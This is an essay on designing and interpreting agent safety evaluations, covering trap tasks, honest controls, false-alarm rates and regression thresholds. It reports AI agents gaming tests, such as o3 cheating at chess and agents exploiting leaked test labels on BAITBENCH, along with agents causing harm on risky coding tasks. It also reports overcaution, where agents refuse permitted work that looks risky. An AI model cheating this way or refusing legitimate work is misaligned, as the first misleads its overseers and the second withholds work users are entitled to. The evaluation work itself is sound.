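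Wording belongs on that list because it can change the result as much as the choice of scenario does. In 2025, researchers tested Anthropic and OpenAI models on four scenarios, including a chess match against an engine that the models could not beat fairly. With the ordinary instructions, OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in 72% of its runs. Adding "Please don't cheat" reduced the rate to 12%, and asking o3 not to modify the board reduced it to 25%. In a scenario that asked for a faster training script, o3 cheated in 98% of its runs with the ordinary instructions. Testing only one wording per scenario would have produced four precise-looking numbers that depended heavily on one line of text.

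### Three shortcuts and 1,258 runs

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap between the two error bars can be. The benchmark gave seven agents small machine-learning problems, each with a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test set and failed on a hidden one. In the first of three kinds of problem, the same users or devices appeared in both the training and the test data, so an agent could look up their values without learning a general pattern. In the second, the test data contained near-copies of training examples. In the third, the labels were random coin flips, so an honest accuracy was about 50%.

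Two language models judged 1,258 runs for reward hacking, and 57.1% of their verdicts were positive, with a margin of ±2.6 points. That is about the margin expected from 1,258 independent runs. But the rates for the three kinds of problem were 82.5%, 72.5% and 16.3%. Without the third kind, the overall rate would have been 77.5%, a change almost eight times the margin.

If the three kinds were a random sample of all the shortcuts that such data might contain, the standard deviation of their rates, about 36 points, would give a standard error of about 21 points. With only three observations, a 95% interval needs a multiplier of 4.3, so it would extend 89 points either side of 57.1% and include every possible rate. The 1,258 runs measure behaviour on these three kinds of problem well but give almost no information about the average over others.

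Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their three kinds of problem do not cover all the ways in which agents cheat in real work. Contrary to what they say, the benchmark therefore does not establish a lower bound on how often agents will take a score-inflating shortcut when one is available. Agents might take other shortcuts as rarely as they did in the coin-flip problem, and if most shortcuts were like that, the overall rate would be well below 57%.

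The rate on the coin-flip problem is low partly because of the grading rule. Agents working on it often read the forbidden test labels and used them to compare candidate solutions, but the judges were told not to count this unless the final solution also exploited the leak. The size of the dataset also affected how honest agents appeared. Across the three kinds of problem together, the rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000.

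The same project also illustrates the limits of very small numbers of runs. In a preliminary experiment on a different task, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in two of three runs under loose instructions and in none of three when the instructions also asked it to log its experiments. Even if logging had no effect, two cheating runs out of six would both fall in the group without logging one time in five. The researchers later tested a stronger version on their main benchmark, where agents already had to log their work, by also requiring them to judge the validity of each experiment. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the cheating rate was 56.3% with the extra step and 55.6% without it.

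Agents cheated far less often on another suite, the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which offers shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or inferring an answer from nearby metadata. Exploitation rates ranged from 0% to 13.9% across 13 frontier models, compared with 20.8% to 76.1% across the seven agents that Prasad and colleagues tested. The two projects tested different models, so the tasks may not explain the whole gap. Still, a reader who knew only one set of results would have a mistaken idea of what to expect from the other.

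### Predicting a large benchmark from 100 questions

Small test sets can sometimes predict results on large ones well. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) used 100 selected questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000, to estimate recent models' scores on the full test with an average error of just under 2 points. For a model that gets 70% right, a random sample of 100 questions would have a standard error of 4.6 points. By the same reasoning, perhaps five good traps could stand in for several hundred.

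The method uses item response theory, which the designers of exams such as the SAT developed to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In the version that Maia Polo and colleagues use, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−αθ + β))

Here θ is the model's ability, β reflects the question's difficulty, and α describes how strongly success on the question depends on ability. Both θ and α can have several components, one for each kind of skill.

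The researchers first use the complete results of many earlier models to estimate α and β for every question. They then group questions with similar values, choose one from each group, and weight it by the group's size. A new model answers only the chosen questions, and the researchers find the θ that best fits its answers. Finally, they use this θ to predict the model's answers to the remaining questions and combine the predictions with the real answers.

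Most of the information therefore comes from the earlier models, which answered all 14,000 questions. Their results show how much the questions differ and which ones models tend to get right or wrong together. A team with five traps does not have this information. The method also predicts only the score on those 14,000 questions, which is still benchmark accuracy, but for a larger benchmark. Whether the questions represent anything beyond themselves is a separate problem.

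To use this method for safety, a team would need a large bank of traps and the results of many earlier agents on all of them. It could then save a good deal of money by running only a small selection on each new version. But a team with six secret tasks has no larger bank for those tasks to represent. If it used a public suite instead, developers might already have trained on the tasks.

In the simplest version of the model, which has a single ability θ, raising θ always improves the fit for an agent that passes every trap. The best estimate of θ is therefore infinite, and the predicted pass rate on every other trap is 100%. A prior or another restriction can keep the estimate finite, but the prediction then depends largely on that choice.

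The method also assumes that the new model resembles the earlier ones. Maia Polo and colleagues note that patterns of correct answers can change over time, and that choosing questions directly from those patterns can be unreliable for a model that specialises in one field. They expect item response theory to be more robust if its equation describes the models reasonably well.

In a harder test, *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) calibrates several prediction methods on the weaker models, either the bottom half or the bottom 70%, and then applies them to the top 30%. All but one of the methods that relied on patterns in earlier results did worse than simply averaging the scores on a random sample of questions. The exception, augmented inverse probability weighting, uses its errors on the sampled questions to correct its predictions for the rest.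 This protects it when the new models differ from the earlier ones, but it was significantly less accurate than the other methods when the models were similar.

A safety team is usually in the harder situation, since it tests a new version because that version may differ from its predecessors. Misbehaviour may also fit the equation less well than knowledge does. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used item response theory to reanalyse METR's results on software tasks. Even after accounting for an AI's ability and a task's difficulty, they did not treat repeated runs of the same AI on the same task as independent, because ability and difficulty do not fully describe how a particular AI interacts with a particular task. Twenty runs of one trap partly measure that interaction, which may be absent from the next trap.

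## What can a single honest task show?

An agent can pass some tests by doing nothing. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, grades a run mainly by checking whether a database ends in the correct state. If the right decision is to deny a refund, the database should not change, so an agent that quits immediately passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks.

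The five traps are even more vulnerable to this, because a useless agent could pass all of them. An agent that does nothing leaves the test files unchanged and never opens the answer file, so it passes two of the traps. The other three require a report, but an agent could pass those too by ending every job with the same statement that the description conflicts with the tests, a figure cannot be computed, and some data are missing.

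### Detection and false alarms

Each task in the suite has two broad outcomes, depending on whether the agent holds back or goes ahead:

| | The agent holds back | The agent goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Trap | Correct: it avoids the shortcut or reports the problem | Violation: it takes the shortcut |
| Honest task | False alarm: it refuses, or reports a problem that does not exist | Correct: it does the work |

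The detection rate is the share of traps on which the agent holds back, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest tasks on which it does so. An agent can hold back without stopping, for example by fixing a bug without touching the tests. If it attempts an honest task and fails, the result is neither a completion nor a false alarm.

An agent that always refuses has a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%. If it refused at random half the time, both rates would be 50%. Only an agent that can tell traps from honest tasks will have a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate, but a suite containing only traps measures just the detection rate.

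*CURA* (2026) reports the detection and false-alarm rates of a gate that screens tasks before a computer-operating agent starts work. The gate refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks (74%) and none of the more than 330 possible ones. But on 14 tasks it ran out of turns and labeled the task possible by default. The gate missed only seven impossible tasks in total, so at least seven of those 14 were possible, and refusing by default would have caused at least seven false alarms.

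### One pass

A single pass on the honest task shows that the agent does not refuse everything, but it shows little else. By the exact bound used earlier for the traps, one pass is compatible at the 95% level with any true completion rate above 5%.

Suppose an agent wrongly refuses a fixed share of honest tasks and completes the rest. The table shows how easily it would escape notice if the team drew its honest tasks at random:

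| Share wrongly refused | Chance of passing one task | Chance of passing ten different tasks | Tasks needed for a 95% chance of seeing a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 59 |

An agent that refuses one legitimate job in five would annoy its users every day, but it would still pass a single honest task four times out of five. A refusal on that task would be just as hard to generalise from, because the one-sided 95% lower bound on the false-alarm rate would be only 5%.

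The honest task is more useful when combined with the traps. Suppose an agent ignores what a task contains and holds back with probability q each time. It passes five traps and one honest task with probability q⁵(1 − q), which is never more than 6.7%. Without the honest task, the same agent would pass every time if q were 1. Passing all six tasks is therefore reasonable evidence that the agent's caution depends on something in the tasks. That caution could still depend on the wrong thing, such as the word "password", and an honest task that does not contain the word would not reveal this.

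### Fourteen tasks or fourteen runs

As with the traps, rerunning one honest task is no substitute for running different ones. An agent that always refuses the same 20% of honest tasks has an 80% chance of passing all 14 runs of one randomly chosen task, but only about a 4% chance of passing 14 different randomly chosen tasks.

Refusals seem to depend heavily on the task. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports on coding agents under a policy that left every task achievable. Safeguards or refusals caused 18 failures in 1,335 runs across the five affected configurations, and these failures clustered on particular content. Every Claude model in the study refused the same task, which was about protein assembly. A team with that as its only honest task would have concluded that these models refuse everything, and repeating the run would have made the team more confident in that wrong conclusion.

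*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence for harmful actions. It ran coding agents four times on each of 212 risky tasks. In about 82% of the task and agent combinations scored for safety, all four runs had the same result, harmful or harmless.

### An honest task has to look risky

Ordinary tasks are a poor test for false alarms because nothing in them looks risky. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) builds each family of four tasks around one workflow: an ordinary task, a permitted task that looks risky, a forbidden task that looks routine, and an openly harmful task. GPT-5.5 acted safely on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 99.9% and 40.4%.

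Some of the uncompleted tasks may have been too hard for the agents. But an "uncensored" variant of the open model Qwen3.8-27B completed 90.2% of the risky-looking permitted tasks, compared with 37.1% for the standard model. This suggests that the agents could have done most of these tasks and that caution explains much of the gap. The uncensored variant was also much less safe, scoring 66.4% on the forbidden tasks, compared with 97.4% for the standard model.

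The false-alarm rate can be much lower when the honest tasks contain less to worry about. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with add-on "skills", which are packages of instructions and code from third parties. It used 91 malicious tasks and 50 benign ones built from the same kinds of workflow with the attack removed. Most of the systems were not overcautious on any of the benign tasks. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a minimal set of tools, which was overcautious on five. It also blocked 30 of the 91 attacks, more than any other model with the same tools.

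The two projects tested different models, so the tasks may not explain all of the difference. Still, a team that wants its one honest task to reveal overcaution should make that task look as much like a trap as possible.

### Giving every trap a twin

A matched control, or twin, copies a trap and changes only the detail that makes acting wrong. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) includes a safe twin in which a user asks an agent to share a report with an authorised colleague in the finance department, which company policy permits. An agent that refuses both this request and its forbidden counterpart is reacting to what the two have in common. The team could write similar twins for its own traps:

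| Trap | What changes in the twin | The agent passes the twin if |
|---|---|---|
| Editable tests | The instruction asks it to update the tests | it fixes the bug and updates them |
| Readable answer file | The instruction asks it to check its result against the file | it opens the file and reports whether the two agree |
| Impossible specification | The description and the test agree | its solution passes and it reports no conflict |
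| Inventable metric | A script can compute the missing figure | the table contains the correct figure |
| Missing data | The dataset is complete | it writes the summary without warning of gaps |

The team's existing honest task combines writable tests, an odd-looking description and complete data. If the agent refuses it, the team cannot tell which of these features caused the refusal. A twin matches a trap in everything except what makes the twin honest, so if the agent fails a twin, the team can narrow down the cause.

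Scoring tasks in pairs also makes a test harder to pass by luck or by a fixed habit. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, and it gets credit only if it handles both correctly. Agents that always act or always refuse score 0%, and one that chooses at random without regard to content can expect at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On five pairs, a random agent would have at most a 0.1% chance of a perfect score, compared with 6.7% on five traps and one honest task.

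Even with twins, a test set needs many tasks. An agent that passes all five twins could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 45%, the same upper bound that passing all five traps would put on its failure rate.

### A personal assistant and 147 controls

In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) used matched controls to test Fo, a personal assistant made by their own company, Wajo AI. They simulated businesses with websites, inboxes and phone lines, and a user who answers the assistant's questions.

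In one kind of trap, the user hints at sending a message without authorising it, for example by asking the assistant to "see what Dana thinks" about a draft. The assistant should ask before sending it, and the user then says no. In the control, the user says yes and the assistant has to send the message. Another kind of trap tests whether the assistant shares a private detail with people who should not see it. In its control, the assistant has to share the same detail with someone who needs it, so an assistant that removes everything private will fail.

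The researchers ran 60 traps and 147 controls three times each. They compared Fo with three foundation models that had the same tools and one sentence of instructions, and with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant:

| System | Trap runs without a violation | Control runs passed | User replies per control run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 59% | 95% | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75% | 94% | 0.16 |
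| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 94% | 0.06 |
| OpenClaw | 74% | 92% | not recorded |
| Fo without its guardrails | 88% | 93% | 0.40 |
| Fo | 94% | 91% | 0.42 |

Fo committed far fewer violations than the foundation models, and the controls show that it did not achieve this by refusing everything. Its pass rate on the controls was about 3 to 5 percentage points lower than theirs. For two of the three models, the 95% interval for this difference includes zero, and for GLM 5.3 Flash it runs from 0.3 to 9.2 points. Even 147 controls are too few to settle whether false alarms have risen by three points, so a single honest task cannot settle it.

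The pass rate also misses some of the drawbacks of caution. On the controls, Fo's user had to reply more than twice as often as the users of the foundation models. This is a rough measure, since the simulated user also answers progress reports, and on some controls asking first is part of the task. Fo's privacy guardrail also sometimes removed details that the user had asked to share, such as travel dates, without changing any grade. An honest task needs a pass condition strict enough to detect such removals.

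The company was testing its own product. In addition, 11% of the simulated user's decisions were wrong, but the researchers excluded the runs where an error could have affected the grade. They limit their conclusions to these sets of tasks.

### Safe or incapable?

Benign twins can also show whether an agent was capable of doing the harm it avoided. A coding agent that leaks no passwords while installing a malicious package may have handled the package safely, or may have failed to install it. Feng and colleagues therefore paired each of their 212 risky tasks with a benign version of the same workflow. In one risky task, the agent is asked to merge a code change but should stop because a required check always fails, while in the twin the check succeeds.

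A risky task counted towards an agent's safety score only if the agent passed the task's twin in all four runs. The agent then failed the risky task if it caused harm in any of four runs. Claude Opus 4.8, working in Anthropic's Claude Code software, passed 92.0% of the twins and caused harm on 20.9% of the risky tasks that counted.

Success on the twins was a poor guide to safety. In OpenAI's Codex software, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed 97.2% of them, but Qwen3.8-Max caused harm on 24.3% of the eligible risky tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 63.6%.

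This scoring rule does not measure false alarms. An agent may fail a twin because it cannot do the work or because it wrongly refuses, and the automatic checks cannot distinguish these cases. Either way, the pair is left out of the safety score, so an overcautious agent is scored on fewer tasks but loses no points for wrongly refusing.

Some twins are also imperfect matches. In one risky task, which closely resembles the inventable-metric trap, the agent has to report three figures but the data for one are missing. The task's twin gives clearer guidance about truthful reporting, so Feng and colleagues treat a pass as evidence of a related ability, not as an exact comparison.

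### One-sided tests

A test set affects both what a team knows about its agent and how the team changes it. Anthropic warns that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization." A team that tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. For its own search feature, Anthropic wrote queries that needed a search, such as one about the weather, and queries that did not, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.

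Safety measures can cause the same problem. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) compared several defences on AgentHarm, a benchmark with harmful and benign tasks, and every defence substantially increased refusals of the benign tasks. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), GPT-5.4 with a defensive prompt refused 22 of 40 legitimate requests in Chinese (55%). A test set containing only traps would not have revealed these refusals.

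A team with five traps and one honest task should also avoid combining the results into one score, because an agent that refuses everything gets five out of six, the same score as an agent that does the honest task well but cheats on one trap.

### The honest task as a check on the harness

The team might reply that one honest task is enough because it included the task to confirm that the harness (the software that runs the tests) works, not to measure false alarms.

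A single honest task is enough to expose faults that affect every run. An agent that cannot open files or run commands will pass traps by doing nothing, but it will fail the honest task. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task, a known correct answer that shows the task is solvable and the graders are set up properly. A reference solution does not show that the agent can reach its tools, but a pass on the honest task does.

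Zhuang and colleagues show how much the software around a model can affect its results. When GPT-5.4-mini had only minimal tools, 43 of the 91 attacks succeeded. The other 48 either never triggered or left no evidence. A simple pass-or-fail grader would have counted these as passes, although the model did not refuse or block any of them. In Codex, the number of successful attacks rose to 64, as the agent reached more of the malicious material.

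One honest task can miss a fault confined to a single trap. For example, the answer file may be missing from the trap's folder while the honest task runs perfectly in another project. To rule this out, the team needs either a twin for that trap or a transcript showing that the agent reached the point where it could have cheated.

Detecting an intermittent fault in the harness takes more runs, but they can all use the same honest task, because the team is testing the harness and not the agent's response to different tasks. If the harness loses its tools in 20% of runs, a single run will miss the fault 80% of the time. Running the task 14 times gives a 95% chance of exposing it, provided the fault occurs independently in each run.

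When the agent fails the honest task, the team still has to find out why. One failure in the *CURA* experiments came from the model provider's content filter, not from the agent or the harness. The filter reacted to a plaintext password and some text about jail-escape tests on the screen, and the harness sent the same request again before stopping.

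## When does a fixed set catch a regression, and when does it miss one?

A team can rerun its traps on a new version to detect a regression without knowing what wider population the traps represent. If the old version left the answer file alone in 49 of 50 runs and the new one does so in only 30 of 50, the new version behaves worse on that trap. The wide error bars in the earlier sections came mostly from the choice of tasks, and here both versions face the same tasks.

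### Why the comparison works

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses exams to explain the advantage of testing models on the same questions. If one model scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, the second may have had easier questions. If both took the same exam, easier questions can't explain the ten-point gap, so the gap is stronger evidence of a real difference between the models.

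For each trap in the example suite, the team subtracts the old version's pass rate from the new version's, then averages the differences. Suppose the old version passes an easy trap 99% of the time and a hard one 70% of the time, and an update lowers both rates by ten points. The new rates, 89% and 60%, are still far apart, but both differences are −10 points because the subtraction cancels out each trap's difficulty.

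Miller gives the general formula for two models, A and B, that answer the same n questions:

variance of the paired difference = variance of the unpaired difference − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)/n

Here x_A and x_B are the two models' expected scores on each question. The covariance is positive when the models tend to score low on the same questions. This is likely even for unrelated models, and more likely for two versions of one agent. In Miller's example, a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by a third.

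That formula still treats the questions as a random sample. For a claim about the five traps alone, as with benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty comes from random variation between runs. With ten runs per trap and pass rates near 98% for both versions, the standard error of the average difference is 2.8 points, and it keeps falling as the team adds runs.

Wang warns that this narrow error bar is appropriate only when the specific questions matter, as in a driving theory test with published questions. The team can therefore claim that the new version does worse on these traps, but not that it is less honest in general.

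Consistent mistakes by the grader also tend to cancel when two versions are compared. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) points out that a biased AI grader can still detect a change if its biases are the same for both versions. But it will miss a change that consists entirely of behavior it cannot detect. A grader that never detects invented figures will give both versions a perfect score on the inventable-metric trap, however often the new version invents them.

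Pairing does not remove random variation between runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a paired test on one set of results cannot show whether the difference would hold if someone ran both systems again.

### Five traps, one run each

Suppose the team runs each of the five traps once on each version, and the old version passes all five while the new one fails all five. This is the worst possible result, but it still falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

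The standard test for such data is the sign test, which is equivalent here to the exact form of McNemar's test. It ignores tasks on which the two versions had the same result. If nothing has really changed, each remaining task is equally likely to favour either version, so the probability that all five favour the old version is (1/2)^5, or about 3.1%. A two-sided test also counts the case where all five favour the new version, which doubles the probability to 6.25%. If there were six such tasks and all favoured the old version, the two-sided probability would be about 3.1%, below the conventional 5% threshold.

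A larger test set may not avoid this limit, which depends on the number of tasks whose results differ. Rykhtik (2026), in *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, gave two small models 72 programming tasks and tested whether a second attempt helped when a public check rejected the first answer. The second attempt changed the final result on five tasks for one model (exact p = 0.0625) and six for the other (exact p = 0.03125), and every change was an improvement. Neither result was significant after Rykhtik corrected for four comparisons.

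A safety team that decided in advance to look only for deterioration could use the one-sided value of 3.1%. All five traps would still have to change from pass to fail, because four out of four gives 6.25%.

This design is weak because it runs the old version only once per trap. If a long record shows that the old version passes 98% of runs, even two failures in five runs would be surprising, since an unchanged agent would fail two or more only 0.4% of the time. The team should therefore collect many runs of the old version before it needs them.

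### An agent compared with itself

In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Renor (2026) measured how much results can change when the agent stays the same. He was testing a memory aid for a coding agent built on a version of Google's Gemma 4. When the agent's conversation grew too long and the software shortened it, the aid showed the agent its last finding again.

Before interpreting any difference, Renor ran the agent without the aid twice on the same 48 tasks. Nine tasks (18.75%) had a different result the second time. Six changed from failure to success and three from success to failure, so the unchanged agent appeared to improve by 6.3 percentage points. He calculated that, with this much variation, a comparison of single runs on 48 tasks would detect an effect at least four times out of five only if the effect was about 18 points or more.

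The memory aid then seemed to help. The agent solved 29 of the 48 tasks with it and 25 without it, a gain of 8.3 points. But when Renor tried 50 new tasks, the agent did worse with the aid, solving 18 with it and 23 without. Over all 98 tasks, it solved 47 with the aid and 48 without. If Renor had stopped after the first set, he might have reported a benefit that did not appear in the second.

His figure of 18.75% applies to one small model on tasks it solved about half the time, and chance is most likely to change a result when the pass rate is near 50%. If an agent passes a task with probability p, two runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For a trap with a 98% pass rate, that is only 3.9%. But if a team runs five such traps once on each of two identical versions, there is an 18% chance that at least one result will differ.

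Kaplan ran the same kind of check on a larger scale, asking each of 40 configurations of two small open models the same questions twice. Some of the configurations were deliberately corrupted. Some questions tested whether the model would seek more resources or access than its task required. On those questions, the 95% interval for the difference between the two samples wrongly excluded zero for two of the 40 configurations, which is the 5% expected by chance.

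### Choosing the alarm threshold

A workable rule for the example suite is to run each trap ten times on every new version and raise an alarm if at least a set number of the 50 runs fail. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the probability of exactly k failures is

C(50, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(50 − k)

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs fail. Adding these up from the threshold to 50 gives the probability of an alarm. For an old version that passes 98% of the time:

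| Failures needed for an alarm | Alarm if nothing has changed | Alarm if the pass rate falls to 95% | To 90% | To 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 72% | 97% | over 99% |
| 3 | 8% | 46% | 89% | over 99% |
| 4 | 2% | 24% | 75% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 10% | 57% | 98% |

A threshold of four seems reasonable, since it gives a false alarm in about 2% of checks and almost always catches a fall to 80%. But it misses a fall to 95% three times out of four, even though the agent would be cheating two and a half times as often as before. Lowering the threshold to two would catch most of these smaller regressions, but it would also raise a false alarm in about a quarter of checks on an unchanged agent.

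Only adding runs reduces false alarms and missed regressions at the same time. With 200 runs and a threshold of nine failures, the false alarm rate stays at 2% and the rule catches a fall in the pass rate to 95% about two thirds of the time. With around 400 runs, it would catch that fall about 90% of the time.

These figures also depend on knowing the old pass rate. One failure in 50 runs gives an estimated failure rate of 2%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 11%. If the old version's true failure rate is 5%, the threshold of four will give a false alarm in 24% of checks. Ten failures in 500 runs would narrow the interval to roughly 1% to 4%.

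A change in one trap can also go unnoticed in the total. If the new version passes the answer-file trap half the time and is unchanged on the other four, the rule of four in 50 still catches the change 90% of the time. If it passes that trap 80% of the time, the rule catches the change only 30% of the time. The team can add a second rule that raises an alarm when the model fails any single trap in three of its ten runs. With both rules, the chance of catching the larger change rises to 95% and the smaller one to 39%, while false alarms stay at about 2%.

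It can be easy to miss a regression in one kind of behaviour by looking only at the average score. In a preliminary experiment, Kaplan trained a model on harmful medical advice and tested it on seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score did not change, but the share of acceptable answers on self-interest fell by about 18 points. In a later experiment with new questions, the fall was 12 points.

### Paying for enough runs

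Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, calculates that a team needs about 100 runs per scenario to detect a ten-point fall with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss. He puts the price of a complex task on a leading model at $5 to $15 a run, so testing 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 each time, and testing five traps would cost a tenth of that. His own experiments used 7,605 runs and cost $227, or about three cents a run.

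Bhardwaj recommends a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when the results could reflect either a regression or chance. He also recommends sequential testing, which lets a team stop as soon as it has enough evidence. This uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, in which the team updates a score after each run. The score compares how well two hypotheses explain the results so far.

For example, the team might compare a failure rate of 2% with one of 10%. A failure is five times as likely at the 10% rate, so each failure adds ln 5, or 1.61, to the score. A pass is slightly less likely at that rate, so each pass subtracts 0.085. If the team will accept a 2% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss, it raises an alarm when the score reaches 3.81 and declares the version unchanged when the score falls to −2.28. Twenty-seven passes in a row would end the test, and an agent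 with a 98% pass rate would do that 58% of the time. Three failures in the first 14 runs would raise the alarm. The team should rotate through the traps, or the test might end before every trap has run at least once.

When Bhardwaj evaluated his own tool on three scenarios, sequential testing reduced the number of runs by 78%. The reduction another team would get depends on the error rates it chooses and how large a change it wants to detect.

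Wang found that averaging repeated runs helps most when the two models are similar. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 8 points for the difference to be established, even with pairing. Averaging over repeated answers as well lowered this to 2 to 4 points. When he compared two training runs from the same starting model on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the choice of questions was only about a sixth of that from random variation in the answers. A safety team comparing close versions may also find that random variation in the answers matters more than the choice of questions, although a new habit of cheating could appear in only one trap.

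### False alarms add up

The 2% false-alarm rate applies to every check, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with repeated testing. At the more exact rate of 1.8%, a team that tests 20 unchanged versions has a 30% chance of at least one, and after a year of weekly checks the chance is 61%.

Stricter rules cause far more false alarms. A guide from Anthropic describes a suite of 20 to 50 tasks that runs every night and whenever someone changes the agent's configuration. In the example script, the check fails if any task fails, although the guide allows a lower threshold for a suite of this size. If every task has a 98% pass rate and runs once, an unchanged agent would fail the check on 33% of nights with 20 tasks and on 64% with 50.

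Developers who see an alarm every few nights will be tempted to rerun the check until it passes, which defeats the purpose of the threshold. If four or more failures in 50 trigger an alarm, a version whose pass rate has fallen to 90% still passes the check a quarter of the time. If the team allows three attempts and accepts any pass, that rises to 58%.

A better procedure is to set a low threshold for the first check and decide in advance how to follow up. For example, the team could treat three failures in 50 runs as inconclusive, then run each trap another 40 times and raise an alarm if at least nine of these 200 new runs fail. It should leave the first 50 runs out of the second count, because it reruns the traps only when those runs were unusually bad.

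| | Four failures in 50 | Three in 50, then nine in 200 new runs |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per check | 1.8% | 0.16% |
| Chance of a false alarm in 52 weekly checks | 61% | 8% |
| Catches a fall to 95% | 24% | 31% |
| Catches a fall to 90% | 75% | 89% |
| Catches a fall to 80% | 99% | over 99% |
| Average runs per check on an unchanged agent | 50 | 66 |

The two-step rule does better on every measure. It needs only about a third more runs on average, because the team seldom needs the second step. During the follow-up, the team should also rerun the old version, in case a grader or other software has changed, and read the transcripts of the failures. If a transcript shows a clear violation of a kind the old version never produced, the team should investigate it even if the count stays below the threshold.

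The baseline should stay the same from one version to the next. If each new version is one point worse than the last, a team that resets its baseline with every release could miss the whole decline, because no comparison between consecutive versions is likely to reveal it. After ten such versions, the pass rate will have fallen from 98% to 88%, and a threshold based on the original version will raise an alarm about 87% of the time.

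### Changes that no trap covers

Suppose an update makes the agent more likely to send private data to outside websites. None of the five traps involves outside websites, so the agent's pass rate on them stays at 98%. The alarm will go off in 1.8% of checks, as often as if nothing had changed. Ten times as many runs would give the team a more precise estimate of that pass rate but would not help them detect the regression.

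Even a closely related test can miss the change. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a company tells its coding agent not to log an insurance system's full responses, because they may contain personal data. To shorten the configuration file, someone deletes this instruction, which seems safe because a script already checks for fields labelled as personal. The agent then logs a full response, and the script misses a customer's name and telephone number because they are in an unlabelled free-text field. The suite catches this only because a separate check looks for full responses in the logs.

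Whether a test catches a regression also depends on its settings. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice that was 75% harmful. When the model could reason before answering, its self-interest score was only 1.2 points below that of a copy trained on correct advice, well within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. A team that tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have found no regression, and the problem could have appeared later if an operator reduced reasoning to save money. Kaplan created this change deliberately in a small model, so it may not be typical, but it is a good reason to rerun a safety suite when a setting changes as well as when the model does.

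A new version might also score higher on the traps because it has become better at recognising tests. The comparison would then show an improvement that does not extend to real work. Kaplan found no sign that this affected his results, though he could not rule it out.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In early 2026, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude Code had become worse at programming. Some of their evidence was weak. VentureBeat reports that on 12 April the company BridgeMind claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its hallucination test. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first result came from six tasks and the second from 30. He said that on the six tasks in both runs, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of a single answer. Most of the apparent decline therefore came from changing the test. (BridgeMind and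 Calcraft give different figures for the first run, presumably because they scored it differently.)

An analysis by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, was harder to dismiss. She examined 6,852 session files and reported that the agent had begun to do less research before editing code. Her data covered real work that no small suite would include, but she could not compare the same work before and after, because people's tasks can change over two months. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions another possible explanation, that people get used to a tool that once impressed them and start to notice its flaws.

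According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. But on 23 April it reset every subscriber's usage limits and wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that three product changes had made Claude Code worse, while the API other developers use was unaffected.

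| Change | In effect | Result of testing before release | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower scores, much shorter delays | Complaints from users |
| A bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | No problem found | Reports from users, then over a week of investigation |
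| A prompt limiting the length of the model's messages | 16 to 20 April | No regressions in several weeks | A broader set of evaluations |

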